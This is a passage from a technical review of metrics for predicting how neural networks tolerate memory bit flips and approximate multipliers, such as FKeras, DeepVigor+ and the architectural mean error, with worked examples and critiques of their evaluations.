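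It is also unclear why the index works at a fixed bit error rate. A layer with ten times as many neurons has ten times as many corrupted ones, so on average the faults hit the same share of relevance in every layer. The correlation could come from chance, which would give small layers more unusually bad cases. If each neuron has a 2% chance of being wrong, a layer of 100 neurons has two wrong ones on average, but four or more about one time in seven. A layer of 10,000 neurons almost never has 400 or more, which is the same share.

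Two of the traffic-sign networks show how the index can fail. The network with the lowest index, 0.109×10⁻³, misclassified 2.60% of test images without faults. The network with the best validation error had twice the index, 0.217×10⁻³, but misclassified only 0.99%. This more accurate network was much more tolerant at low bit error rates, despite its worse index, but its predictions deteriorated faster at high rates.

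Schorn and colleagues suggest that good fault-free performance adds resilience that the index doesn't capture. Wider margins between the top two classes would add such resilience. The exception matters because memory faults are far rarer in normal use than in the validation, where about 2.4% of 8-bit values contained a flipped bit.

The index also doesn't account for the number format. Schorn and colleagues converted each network to 8 bits in two ways, using either a scale wide enough for the largest value or a narrower scale that clips rare outliers. In most networks, bit flips changed significantly more predictions with the wider scale, because each flip changed the value by more. The index is the same for both versions. It is also the same for copies trained with different random seeds, although Pyne and colleagues found large differences in tolerance between such copies.

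A network with a low index can be more exposed to other faults. On CIFAR-10, the network with the lowest index performed about eight times as many operations per image as the one with the highest, so faults in the arithmetic units would have more time to affect it.

*FTT-NAS* (2020) injects faults into each candidate network during its search instead of relying on an index. It builds all the candidates from one shared set of weights to avoid training each one separately. Injecting faults takes more computation than adding up layer sizes, but the result can reflect the chosen fault model.

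### One weight, its gradient and its curvature

Scores from derivatives start from the loss, which training has made small by adjusting the weights. The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which describe how fast the slopes themselves change. For a single weight, this is the curvature of the loss. If a fault changes one weight by δ, the slope g and curvature h give an estimate of the damage:

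change in loss ≈ gδ + ½hδ²

Training tends to end where the slopes are close to zero, so for all but the smallest changes the curvature usually matters more. (Some training methods look for flat regions of the loss for this reason.)

Suppose the 8-bit weight of 0.1 from the earlier example, with a scale of 0.01, has a slope of 0.01 and a curvature of 2. Suppose also that the neuron's total turns negative once the weight falls below −0.2. ReLU then sets the output to zero, so lowering the weight further makes no difference. The last column assumes that the estimate is exact until the weight reaches −0.2.

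| Bit flipped | Change in weight | Loss change from slope | From slope and curvature | Actual, with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lowest | +0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| second highest | +0.64 | 0.0064 | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| highest (the sign) | −1.28 | −0.0128 | 1.626 | 0.087 |

The slope alone wrongly predicts that flipping the sign bit would improve the network. Adding the curvature corrects this but makes the sign bit look four times as dangerous as the second-highest bit, when it is actually much less dangerous. The estimate is reliable only close to the current weight, and flipping the sign bit changes the weight by −1.28, far beyond the point where ReLU starts to output zero.

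The formula can also underestimate the damage. If a neuron is inactive on every test image, its weights have zero slope and zero curvature, so they look harmless. But a bit flip that makes one of those weights much larger could still activate the neuron and change the network's prediction. In 32-bit floating point, the estimate is unusable. Flipping the highest exponent bit of the weight in the earlier example adds 3.4×10³⁷, and the formula predicts a loss of about 10⁷⁵.

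### How well FKeras ranks sensitive bits

*FKeras* (Weng, Meza and colleagues, 2024) applied these derivatives to small networks with weights of at most 8 bits, where a bit flip can't produce such large values. Three of the four test networks compress data from a particle detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, on chips exposed to roughly 1,000 times the radiation found in space. The fourth classifies CIFAR-10 images.

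The CIFAR-10 network has about 57,000 weights, so its full Hessian would have 3.3 billion entries. FKeras calculates only the few directions in which the loss curves most sharply. If v is one of these directions, λ the curvature along it and θ the list of all weights, the scores are

Σ λ (v · θ) v

which gives one number per weight. For a network with a single weight, this is simply the curvature times the weight, or 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 in the example. Time and memory grow in proportion to the number of weights instead of its square.

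All bits of a weight get the same score. FKeras therefore ranks the highest bits of all weights first, sorted by score, then all the second-highest bits, and so on. The second-highest bit of a critical weight thus always comes after the highest bit of an unimportant one. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that mixing bit positions would work better.

They checked the rankings by flipping every weight bit in turn. For the CIFAR-10 network alone, this meant testing 459,520 flips on 8,313 images each, or 3.8 billion inferences. The table gives the rank correlation between each predicted order and the measured damage. "Bit order" is a baseline that ranks the highest bits first and otherwise follows the order in which the software stores the weights.

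| Network | Weight bits | Sensitive bits | Bit order, all bits | Hessian, all bits | Bit order, highest bits only | Hessian, highest bits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, small | 10,240 | 100% | 0.46 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.75 |
| Detector, medium | 12,720 | 63.5% | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Detector, large | 61,344 | 6.5% | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 459,520 | 82.7% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

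Across all bits, the Hessian added at most 0.04 to the baseline and nothing on CIFAR-10. Most of the ranking came from knowing that high bits matter more than low ones. The Hessian was much more useful for comparing the same bit in different weights, at least in the detector networks. (For the medium network's highest bits, the paper's text gives 0.508, but its chart shows 0.75.) The gradient did nearly as well as the Hessian, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.67 across all bits.

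The baseline's success on the highest bits of the CIFAR-10 network is surprising, because storage order has no direct connection to sensitivity. The software stores the weights layer by layer, so the result probably means early layers were more sensitive in this network. In the three lowest bit positions, storage order ranked the weights better than the Hessian did.

The large detector network had about 4,000 sensitive bits, compared with 8,080 in the medium network and 10,240 in the small one. It would therefore receive fewer harmful flips at the same bit error rate, although it has the most bits. These counts come from exhaustive fault injection and include every bit whose flip increased the error, however slightly. The Hessian score only ranks bits within each network, so these tests don't show whether it could rank the networks.

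### When a higher bit matters less

In the ReLU example above, the sign bit did less harm than the bit below it. Weng, Meza and colleagues (2025), in *PrioriFI*, found many such exceptions to the rule that a higher bit is more sensitive, and attribute them to masking by later operations such as ReLU. On a scale from −1 (the rule is always reversed) to 1 (it always holds), the three networks they measured scored only 0.25, 0.32 and 0.40. Many fault-injection tools use the rule to save time, and Kastner Research Group's *PrioriFI @ ASPLOS’26* (2026) warns their designers about these exceptions.

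PrioriFI starts from the Hessian ranking, then uses the result of each injection to decide which bit to flip next. The table shows how much faster than random order each method found half of the sensitive bits.

| Network | Hessian ranking | PrioriFI |
|---|---|---|
| ECON-T-L (detector data) | 22.7 times | 37.5 times |
| SmartPixel-L | 4.2 times | 6.0 times |
| CIFAR-10-L | 7.0 times | 6.7 times |

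The figure in the first row needs some caution. If ECON-T-L is the large detector network from the earlier tests, only 6.5% of its bits are sensitive. Flipping bits in random order finds half of the sensitive ones after about half of all bits have been flipped. A perfect ranking would find them after 3.3%, so no method could be more than about 15 times faster than random order. The figure may instead refer to half of the accumulated error, or to a different version of the network.

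PrioriFI depends on injected faults, so it is also no longer a score from the network alone. *TreeFI* points out that methods of this kind find the most sensitive parts of a network but don't estimate its overall failure rate.

### How much error a neuron can absorb

*DeepVigor* (Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues, 2023) tests errors of different sizes at a neuron's output to find the range that leaves the predicted class unchanged, rather than extrapolating from the slope.

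Suppose class 1 leads class 2 by 6 to 4, and each unit of a neuron's output adds 0.8 to class 1's score and 0.3 to class 2's. An error δ in the neuron's output changes the lead to 2 + 0.5δ. The prediction changes only if δ is below −4, so an upward error of any size is harmless.

If the neuron's correct output is 5, stored in 32-bit floating point, only two bits are critical. Flipping the sign bit changes 5 to −5, an error of −10. Flipping the highest exponent bit, which is 1, changes 5 to almost zero, an error of about −5. Flipping any other exponent bit either makes the number larger or halves it to 2.5, and flipping a fraction bit changes it by at most 2. The neuron's vulnerability factor for this image is therefore 2 out of 32, or 6.25%.

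In a real network, later activation functions and pooling rule out such a simple formula, so DeepVigor finds the limits by trial:

1. Add a very large error to the neuron's output and calculate the gradient of the lead of the original top class. If this gradient is zero for almost all images, skip the neuron, because errors there can't change the prediction.
2. For the remaining neurons, search for the smallest upward and downward errors that change the class, running the network again for each value tried.
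3. Flip each bit of the neuron's correct output, calculate the resulting error, and check whether it lies outside the safe range. This step needs no further runs.

The first step eliminated up to 48% of neurons. The method needed 9.1 runs per neuron on average, compared with 32 for exhaustive injection, which flips every bit, so it was about 3.5 times faster.

Ahmadilivani and colleagues checked the ranges by injecting random faults into six networks, from small fully connected ones to AlexNet and VGG-16. On test images the analysis hadn't used, at least 99.9% of the faults DeepVigor labelled critical changed the prediction, and at least 99.9% of those it labelled harmless didn't. In AlexNet, the layers' vulnerability factors closely followed the accuracy loss measured by injecting faults into each layer.

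That is much better agreement than any of the faster scores achieved, but DeepVigor comes close to running the experiment whose result it is meant to predict. It runs the network with an error in each neuron and saves time mainly by not testing every bit. It also covers only errors in neuron outputs, so its range for a single neuron doesn't describe the effect of a faulty weight in a convolutional layer, which corrupts a whole channel.

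### DeepVigor+ and whole networks

Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues (2024), in *DeepVigor+*, extended the method to weights and made it fast enough for larger networks. They argue that relevance and gradients are poor substitutes for fault injection because neither gives the probability that a fault changes the predicted class. They add that gradients describe the effect of small changes, while faults can cause large ones.

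The new version first calculates the errors that a single flipped input bit could cause at a neuron's output, and groups them by powers of two. It ignores errors smaller than 2⁻¹⁰ and treats any larger than 2¹⁰ as critical. It then searches these powers of two for the safe range, starting with an error of 1 and trying larger or smaller values depending on whether the class changes. Finally, it adds up the share of possible errors outside that range. If 1.5% of them are too far below zero and 2% are too far above, the vulnerability factor is 3.5%.

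For weights, DeepVigor+ adds the same error to every position in the affected channel. The real error at each position depends on the activation there, but this simplification lets one search cover all the weights of a filter. To save more time, the method can examine a random 10% of channels and only a few neurons or weights in each. For a channel with 1,024 neurons, it examines log₂(1,024), or ten.

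With this sampling, an Nvidia A100 GPU took 8.7 minutes to analyze VGG-11, 19.4 minutes for ResNet-18 on ImageNet and 46 minutes for ResNet-34. A complete analysis of ResNet-34 would take 18.5 days. The ResNet-18 analysis needed about 24,000 runs of the network, compared with 357,000 for the sampling method that Ruospo and colleagues proposed in 2023.

Newer fault-injection methods have narrowed this advantage. Compared with the same 2023 baseline, *TreeFI* needs on average 44.9 times fewer injections for activations and 11.2 times fewer for weights, while DeepVigor+ needs 9 to 21 times fewer runs for activations and 59 to 96 times fewer for weights. They were tested on different networks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that direct injection may now take less computation for activations.

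DeepVigor+ checks its accuracy by flipping every weight bit in 15% of the channels of six networks. The average error in a channel's vulnerability factor was between 0.82 and 0.98 percentage points, just within the one-point limit common for fault injection. However, the factors for whole networks are themselves small, as the table shows for the most and least vulnerable of the six, both trained on CIFAR-100.

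| Network | Fault-free accuracy | Vulnerability factor |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.97% | 1.19% |
| MobileNetV2 | 61.27% | 2.76% |

The gap between these extremes is 1.57 points, less than twice the average error for a channel. Random errors would mostly cancel over thousands of channels, but treating every large error as critical always raises the factor. If this bias is similar in all networks, the ranking could still be right. The team didn't check the ranking of whole networks against fault injection.

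The formula for a whole network also gives every layer equal weight, whatever its size. Suppose one layer has 1,000 values and a factor of 10%, and another has 99,000 values and a factor of 1%. Their average is 5.5%, but a fault that is equally likely to hit any value would change the predicted class only 1.09% of the time. Ahmadilivani and colleagues describe the average as the probability that a fault changes the predicted class, which is true only if faults are equally likely to hit each layer.

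Some of the results agree with direct measurements. MobileNetV2 also had the highest share of critical faults in the hardware simulation by Tonetto and colleagues. Early layers were generally the most vulnerable in ResNet-18, as in the profile by Debnath and colleagues. The deeper ResNet-34 was less vulnerable than ResNet-18 on the same dataset. But MobileNetV2 was the least accurate of the six networks, so narrow margins could partly explain its high factor.

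DeepVigor+ covers only convolutional layers, 32-bit floating-point numbers and single flipped bits. Its developers expect it to extend to integers and transformers, but each new operation needs its own analysis of how errors spread. Approximate multipliers are harder to score because they cause small errors in many neurons at once, while DeepVigor+ tests one neuron or channel at a time. A score for them therefore has to include the multiplier's error statistics.

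## Computing a score from the multiplier's errors and the network

Engineers can list an approximate multiplier's output for all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit inputs, so they know its errors in advance. A score for approximation can therefore start from those errors, without a fault model. The simplest scores reduce the errors to one number and ignore the network. More complex scores combine the errors with the sizes of the network's layers or with the values those layers multiply.

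### Statistics of the multiplier alone

The 2-bit circuit that Kulkarni and colleagues designed, whose only error is to return 7 instead of 9 for 3×3, is a convenient example.

| Statistic | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| error rate | share of input pairs with a wrong product | 6.25% |
| mean error, or bias (μ) | average error, keeping its sign | −0.125 |
| mean absolute error | average size of the error | 0.125 |
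| variance (σ²) | average squared distance from the mean error | 0.234 |
| spread (σ) | square root of the variance | 0.484 |
| root-mean-square error | square root of the average squared error | 0.5 |
| maximum error | size of the largest error | 2 |

*TRAM* (2026) lists the error rate, the maximum error and a scaled mean absolute error as the common ways to describe a circuit's errors. All three ignore the sign of each error, so they can't distinguish errors that cancel in a long sum from errors that build up.

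Ansari, Mrazek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy and Hardware Efficiency of Neural Networks Using Approximate Multipliers*, looked for the statistics that separate good multipliers from bad ones. They tried 600 multipliers in a small fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits and in LeNet-5, trained on photographs of house numbers. After inserting each multiplier, they retrained the network for five steps and counted the multiplier as good if the network was then more accurate than with exact multiplication. Some multipliers met this standard, perhaps because small errors reduce overfitting.

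Three methods of ranking the statistics all put the variance first, and the root-mean-square error also ranked high. A classifier using these two statistics sorted about 86% of 100 unseen circuits correctly. But the test treats a circuit that lowers accuracy by 0.1 points the same as one that ruins the network, so the result is little help in estimating how much accuracy a network would lose.

The later *Learning the Error Features of Approximate Multipliers for Neural Network Applications* (2023) included larger networks such as VGG and ResNet, and reached different conclusions. According to the summary in *An Architectural Error Metric for CNN-Oriented Approximate Multipliers*, it singled out the mean error, the mean absolute error and the error rate, but not the variance.

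*The Effects of Approximate Multiplication on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kim, Del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical argument for using the spread of a multiplier's errors. The paper's main circuit makes products 5.9% too small on average. When a neuron adds up many products, the individual errors average out, so every output of the layer shrinks by about 5.9% and the outputs keep their order. Variation around that average is harmful because it can change which output is largest.

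### Why bias matters in some studies and not in others

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "mean error". The circuit that Kim and colleagues used handles signs separately, so it turns 100 into about 94 and −100 into about −94. These errors of −6 and +6 cancel, so μ is zero if positive and negative products balance, even though every product is about 6% too small in magnitude. A multiplier for unsigned numbers whose results are always too low has a negative μ, and its errors shift a neuron's total instead of rescaling it.

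The studies also differ in whether anything removes the bias before they measure accuracy. Trommer, Waschneck and Kumar point out in *Combining Gradients and Probabilities for Heterogeneous Approximation of Neural Networks* (2022) that retraining can absorb a constant error into the neurons' bias terms or into batch normalization. Ansari and colleagues retrained every network, which may be why only one of their three ranking methods put the mean error near the top.

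Kim and colleagues adjusted batch normalization to suit the circuit without retraining, multiplying each stored mean by 0.941 and each stored variance by 0.885 (0.941²). This lowered the classification error of ResNet-50 from 31.7% to 27.2% and that of ResNet-152 from 31.2% to 25.2%. A purely relative bias had therefore added 4.5 to 6 percentage points of error. VGG-16 had no batch normalization to adjust, so the shrinkage accumulated. If each layer returns 94.1% of the correct value, 13 convolutional layers return about 45%. The biased circuit did badly in this network, while one with a mean error close to zero did well.

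Hardware can also remove the bias with a constant correction, which cancels the mean error but leaves the spread. Armeniakos and colleagues report the argument that variance therefore matters more than the mean. Zervakis, Frustaci and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Highly Approximated Multipliers in DNN Inference*, use a correction that also reduces the spread. One of their circuits ignores the lowest bits of each activation, so the error in each product is the weight times the ignored part. Suppose the weights are 10, 12 and 14 and the ignored parts are 3, 1 and 2. The neuron loses 30 + 12 + 28 = 70. The correction adds up the ignored parts and multiplies the sum once by the average weight, which gives 6 × 12 = 72, so the remaining error is 2.

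This method cut power by 45% across six networks, with an average accuracy loss below 1% and no retraining. A score based on the uncorrected multiplier's bias would be badly wrong for that design. Bias is most useful as a predictor when the network runs exactly as trained, and spread matters more once retraining or a correction has removed the bias.

### The accumulated distortion score

Alahakoon, Saadat and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Multiplier Induced Error Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, combine the bias and spread of the multiplier's errors with the layer sizes in one formula. It treats each layer as a matrix multiplication. An n×m matrix of activations times an m×p matrix of weights gives n×p outputs, and each output is the sum of m products. For a convolution with 64 filters of size 3×3, 64 input channels and a 56×56 output, n is 3,136, m is 576 and p is 64.

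The derivation has five steps:

1. Treat the error in each product as a random number with mean μ and variance σ², uncorrelated with the other errors.
2. Add up m such errors. Their sum has mean mμ and variance mσ².
3. Find the expected square of the sum, which is its variance plus its squared mean, or mσ² + m²μ².
4. Multiply by the number of outputs, n × p.
5. Add up the results for all layers.

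The score is therefore

score = Σ n·p·(mσ² + m²μ²)

and a higher score should mean lower accuracy. With σ = 0.002 and μ = 3×10⁻⁵, the variance term in the example layer is 576 × 0.002² = 0.0023 and the bias term is 576² × (3×10⁻⁵)² = 0.0003. Multiplying their sum by the 200,704 outputs gives about 522.

To test the score, Alahakoon and colleagues added random errors to every multiplication in ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 and ran the networks on ImageNet images. They varied μ from 0 to 3×10⁻⁵ and σ from 0 to 0.002. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's top five guesses, fell from over 80% to below 10% in the worst settings. The rank correlation between score and accuracy was −0.862, so settings with higher scores usually had lower accuracy.

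This is a fairly easy test, because the settings range from no error to enough to ruin the network's accuracy. The paper does not give the same correlation for σ or μ alone, so it is unclear how much the formula adds to knowing that larger errors do more harm.

Adding random errors is also a quick way to estimate accuracy directly. A batch of images took 31 milliseconds with random errors, 301 with GPU simulation of the approximate circuit and 4,567 on the FPGA. The score takes even less computation, because it needs only μ, σ and the layer sizes.

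### When the bias term dominates

Bias dominates the distortion only when |μ| is well above σ/√m, the value at which the bias and variance terms are equal. Alahakoon and colleagues conclude that bias dominates in networks of realistic size because the bias term grows with m² and the variance term only with m, but the result also depends on μ and σ. The table compares several multipliers in a layer with m = 576. The units differ between rows, but this doesn't affect the comparison within each row.

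| Multiplier | Size of μ | σ | Threshold | Larger term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random errors, largest μ and σ tested | 3×10⁻⁵ | 0.002 | 8.3×10⁻⁵ | variance |
| FPGA multiplier, no correction | 1.85×10⁻⁵ | 0.0262 | 1.1×10⁻³ | variance |
| FPGA multiplier, standard correction | 1.2×10⁻⁵ | 0.0161 | 6.7×10⁻⁴ | variance |
| 2-bit circuit from the example above | 0.125 | 0.484 | 0.020 | bias |
| 8-bit circuit without its seven lowest columns | 192 | 115 | 4.8 | bias |

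The figures in the last row come from Zervakis and colleagues. The circuit in that row leaves out the logic for the lowest part of the product, so all its errors have the same sign, and its bias is 40 times the threshold. The claim is right for such circuits.

It is mostly wrong for the errors that Alahakoon and colleagues tested. For this layer size and their largest μ, the bias term is larger only if σ is below 0.00072, which covers less than a fifth of the tested range. In the widest 3×3 layers of ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, where m is 4,608, the two terms are about equal at the largest μ and σ.

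The FPGA test gives even clearer evidence that the score depends on the spread of the multiplier's errors. The team changed the multiplier's adjustable correction step by step. Accuracy rose from 72.4% without correction to 77.5% at the standard setting, while the score fell from 2.81 million to 1.06 million, a factor of 2.648. The variance fell by the same factor, so bias had no visible effect on the score.

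Accuracy didn't follow the bias either. The setting with almost no bias gave 75.8% accuracy, while the most accurate setting had a bias 57 times larger. Across the twelve settings, the rank correlation with accuracy works out at −0.99 for σ and only −0.36 for the size of the bias, μ.

It is also unclear which network ran on the FPGA. It is MobileNet in the paper's text but ResNet-50 in the table of results. The scores fit ResNet-50. In each layer, n × p × m is the number of multiplications, so the variance part of the score is σ² times the total number of multiplications in the network. Dividing the published scores by σ² gives about 4.09 billion in every row, which matches the count for ResNet-50 and is far more than the usual versions of MobileNet do.

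### What the distortion score leaves out

The formula counts the errors that each layer creates but not how later layers change them. The next layer multiplies an error by its weights and can make it larger. Batch normalization can too, if it divides by a small standard deviation. Alahakoon and colleagues call their score a conservative upper bound because ReLU can't increase the difference between a correct value and a wrong one. They are right about ReLU, but because these other steps can increase the difference, the bound doesn't hold for a whole network.

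The same score can also go with very different accuracies. With the largest random errors tested, the score for ResNet-50 would be roughly 20,000, and random errors pushed accuracy below 10% in the worst cases. On the FPGA, even the best setting had a score of 1.06 million, yet accuracy was 77.5%. One likely reason is that the team measured the FPGA multiplier's σ on evenly distributed random inputs. This type of multiplier makes larger errors on larger products, and most products in a network are small. The random errors, by contrast, had the same spread for products of every size.

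Comparing networks is even harder. When the variance term dominates, the score ranks networks by how many multiplications they do, so it always rates a small network as more tolerant than a large one. But in the 2020 ResNet study, ResNet-8 lost about four times as much accuracy as ResNet-50 with the DM1 multiplier, even though ResNet-50 does many more multiplications.

A better comparison would measure the error relative to the size of the correct output. For the main circuit that Kim and colleagues tested, the variance of the error within a channel was 3.8% of the variance of the output in ResNet-50, compared with 14.9% in MobileNetV2 and 20.4% in Xception, another network with depthwise convolutions. Depthwise layers add up few products, so their errors have less chance to average out. These results support the idea that depthwise layers are fragile under approximation, at least when the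 spread of the errors is the main problem. The distortion score, however, would rank MobileNetV2 above ResNet-50, because MobileNetV2 does less arithmetic.

### Deriving the architectural mean error

*An Architectural Error Metric for CNN-Oriented Approximate Multipliers* proposes the architectural mean error, which estimates the average error in the last approximate layer. It doesn't measure the spread of the errors, but it accounts for which values the network multiplies and how errors pass from layer to layer. The researchers chose the average because, of the 13 statistics they compared for that layer in VGG-16 and ResNet-18, it correlated most strongly with accuracy.

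The first assumption is that the values in a layer are enough to estimate its average error. If a neuron adds up N products, p(x) is the share of activations equal to x, and f(w) is the share of weights equal to w, the layer's own average error is

N × Σ p(x) × f(w) × ε(x, w)

where ε(x, w) is the multiplier's error for that pair of inputs and the sum covers all pairs. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, with hundreds of multipliers, the correlation between this estimate and the measured average exceeded 0.99.

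Spread is harder to estimate from the same information. When Trommer and colleagues predicted the error's spread in ResNet-8's layers, the multiplier's mean relative error alone gave a correlation of 0.546. Including the overall distribution of values raised it to 0.767, and using many small samples of the input raised it to 0.997. Small samples help because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a neuron often receives mostly dark or mostly bright values and its errors are not independent. Correlation between errors changes the spread of their sum but not its average, so the architectural mean error has an advantage over the distortion score here.

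The second assumption is the rule mentioned earlier, in which α is a fixed multiple for each layer:

output error = α × input error + the layer's own error

α is found by running the network with a few approximate multipliers and measuring the errors before and after each layer. It is usually close to 1. Batch normalization fits the rule exactly, because it multiplies every error in a channel by a fixed factor. At a residual connection, the two average errors add up. For ReLU and max pooling, the calculation includes only errors on the values that get through, so these steps can be left out.

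For example, suppose both layers of a two-layer network use the 2-bit circuit, which has an error of −2 when both inputs are 3.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| products per neuron | 100 | 200 |
| activations equal to 3 | 10% | 20% |
| weights equal to 3 | 5% | 10% |
| expected number of 3×3 products | 0.5 | 4 |
| layer's own average error | −1 | −8 |

If α is 0.5 for the second layer, the final average error is 0.5 × (−1) + (−8) = −8.5. Using the circuit's ordinary mean error of −0.125, which weights all input pairs equally, would give −31.25, nearly four times as large.

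The calculation can also start with the network. Each 3×3 product in layer 1 counts as half, because α halves its error, so the network has a weighted count of 0.5 × 0.5 + 4 = 4.25 such products. Multiplying this count by the multiplier's error of −2 gives −8.5, as before. Counting every input pair this way produces a table of weighted counts that doesn't depend on the multiplier. To score another circuit, the engineer multiplies each count by that circuit's error for the same pair and adds up the results.

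### Results with 1,481 multipliers

The researchers tested the score with 1,481 unsigned 8-bit multipliers, 500 of them from EvoApprox8b, on seven combinations of network and dataset. They used the same multiplier throughout each network and didn't retrain the network. The table gives the linear correlation of several statistics with accuracy, and the average error in predicting accuracy from the architectural mean error. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for multipliers with a negative mean and the second for those with a positive one. A good score has a first number near 1 and a second near −1, because accuracy should be highest when the mean is close to zero.

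| Network and dataset | Variance | Error rate | Mean error | Architectural mean error | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | −0.18 | −0.63 | 0.22 / −0.28 | 0.84 / −0.77 | 1.95% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | −0.02 | −0.38 | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.92 / −0.86 | 6.33% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | −0.38 | 0.12 / −0.89 | 0.84 / −0.90 | 3.50% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.12 | −0.46 | 0.30 / −0.91 | 0.91 / −0.91 | 3.29% |
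| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 0.09 | −0.45 | 0.58 / −0.75 | 0.85 / −0.79 | 4.85% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 0.15 | −0.51 | 0.21 / −0.89 | 0.94 / −0.74 | 3.71% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | −0.04 | −0.44 | 0.14 / −0.02 | 0.87 / −0.84 | 3.54% |

The architectural mean error has correlations with absolute values between 0.74 and 0.94 for every combination. The variance, which Ansari and colleagues ranked first, has almost no correlation. The ordinary mean error works well for some ResNets when it is positive, but is nearly useless on ImageNet.

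The score has to account for the network because the same circuit can harm one network much more than another. One comparison covered the best circuits for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The circuit with the largest ordinary mean error reduced accuracy only slightly in both networks. The circuit with the smallest ordinary mean error did little harm to VGG-16 but reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 10%. The architectural mean error was low for the first circuit in both networks and high for the second only in ResNet-50.

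The researchers predicted accuracy from the score by fitting two quadratic curves for each network, one for positive scores and one for negative scores. The prediction errors are relative to the true accuracy, so an error of 3.54% at an accuracy of 70% is about 2.5 percentage points. The errors average 3.9% over the seven combinations, a little more than the 3% in the paper's abstract. An engineer who can accept a loss of only one percentage point of accuracy couldn't choose a multiplier from these predictions alone, but could use them to discard most of the candidates.

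The researchers tested the score on the 500 multipliers from EvoApprox8b, looking for circuits that no other circuit beat on both chip area and accuracy. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the score narrowed the choice to 15 circuits, including all seven that met this criterion. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where many circuits cause almost no loss, the shortlist needed 80 circuits to include all 12. The researchers knew the measured accuracies when they chose the length of each list, so an engineer without those measurements wouldn't know when the list was long enough.

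According to the paper, scoring a circuit is about a million times faster than simulating it. That figure excludes the preparation for each network, which took 10,436 seconds (almost three hours) for VGG-16 on ImageNet, about as long as simulating eight multipliers. Including the preparation and the simulation of the 15 finalists, the search was about 21 times faster than simulating all 500 multipliers.

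### Limits of the architectural mean error

The score can rank multipliers for one network, but there is no evidence that it can rank networks. Each network has its own values of α and its own fitted curves. An average error of −8.5 might be harmless in a network with large outputs but serious in one with small outputs. The fitted curves correct for this, but fitting them requires measured accuracies for that network. The results cover only accuracy losses below 30%, so they don't show whether the score can identify circuits that cause larger losses.

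A score based only on the average error can miss large errors that cancel out. If a multiplier returns 1,000 too much as often as 1,000 too little, the average error can be zero although every product is badly wrong. A positive average error in one layer can also cancel a negative one in another without undoing the damage to individual outputs. The distortion score would reflect both problems because it squares the errors and adds them up layer by layer.

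The tests also left out all 1×1 convolutions in the ResNets, which the researchers kept exact to avoid unexpected losses. These convolutions account for 47% of the multiplications in a typical block of ResNet-50. EfficientNet consists largely of 1×1 and depthwise convolutions, so results for the 3×3 layers of VGG and ResNet are weak evidence of how well it would tolerate approximation. Kim and colleagues found that 1×1 convolutions tolerate approximation well because they add up products from many channels. Extending the work to EfficientNet might therefore be harder for the depthwise layers, though only a test could show this.

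### Scores for one layer and one multiplier

A designer who can use a different multiplier in each layer needs a score for every pairing of layer and multiplier. Trommer and colleagues first train the network with random noise in each layer to learn how much noise the layer can tolerate. They then predict the spread of each multiplier's error in that layer and choose the multiplier that uses the least energy while staying within the limit. After retraining with the chosen multipliers, four ResNets on CIFAR-10 used 70% to 79% less energy for multiplication and lost less than one point of accuracy. Accuracy with the noise predicted accuracy with the real multipliers well up to energy savings of about 60%. Beyond that, the real multipliers gave accuracy several points lower than the noise did, probably because their errors follow patterns and don't spread evenly over the neurons.

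Ren, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *FAMES*, don't need to retrain. They count how often a layer multiplies each pair of values and combine the counts with the slope and curvature of the loss, much as *FKeras* does for single weights. If e is the list of a multiplier's errors for all input pairs, g the slope of the loss for each error and H the table of curvatures, the predicted damage is

change in loss ≈ g·e + ½ e·H·e

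The program calculates g and H once per layer and can then score any number of circuits. It chooses the combination that does the least total damage while staying within an energy limit. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, choosing took 16 minutes, compared with 110 and 134 hours for two evolutionary search methods.

In a ResNet-20 whose layers use different numbers of bits, choosing multipliers by this score worked better than choosing them by mean relative error or the overall size of their errors, because the more accurate circuits went to the layers that affect the loss most. In a 4-bit version, the predicted changes in loss differed from the measured ones but followed the same trend. The method assumes that the total damage is the sum of the damage from each layer, which is not always true.

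*How much is too much error?* (Spantidi and Anagnostopoulos, 2022) treats the problem like film recommendation, where a service guesses how someone will rate a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. The method builds a table of how sensitive layers are to different multipliers and uses it to predict the accuracy loss in the target network. Unlike the other scores, it learns from measured patterns and needs no formula for how errors spread.

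Mixture-of-experts networks are harder to score because a small error can send an input to a different expert and change the output abruptly. A rule with a fixed multiple for each layer can't describe that jump. *AxMoE* (2026), which claims to be the first study of approximate multipliers in these networks, relies on emulating the circuits.

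## Testing a score against measured accuracy loss

Most of the scores described so far come with a correlation that their developers measured on their own choice of networks, circuits and faults. The tests differ so much that a score with a correlation of 0.9 isn't necessarily better than one with 0.7. A fair test of any score has five steps:

1. State what the score ranks: multipliers for one network, layers within a network, or whole networks.
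2. Fix the fault model, the range of fault rates and the measure of failure before computing any scores.
3. Keep some networks out of all fitting and tuning, and test the score on those.
4. Compare the score with trivial baselines, such as the number of weights or layers.
5. Report the size of the prediction errors as well as the correlation.

### Deciding in advance what counts as success

A score that ranks error settings well may still rank architectures badly. Alahakoon and colleagues call their distortion score an "architecture-aware predictor of DNN robustness", but they base this on a rank correlation of −0.862 obtained by varying the size of the errors in three ResNets. That result is good evidence that the score ranks error settings, but very weak evidence that it ranks architectures.

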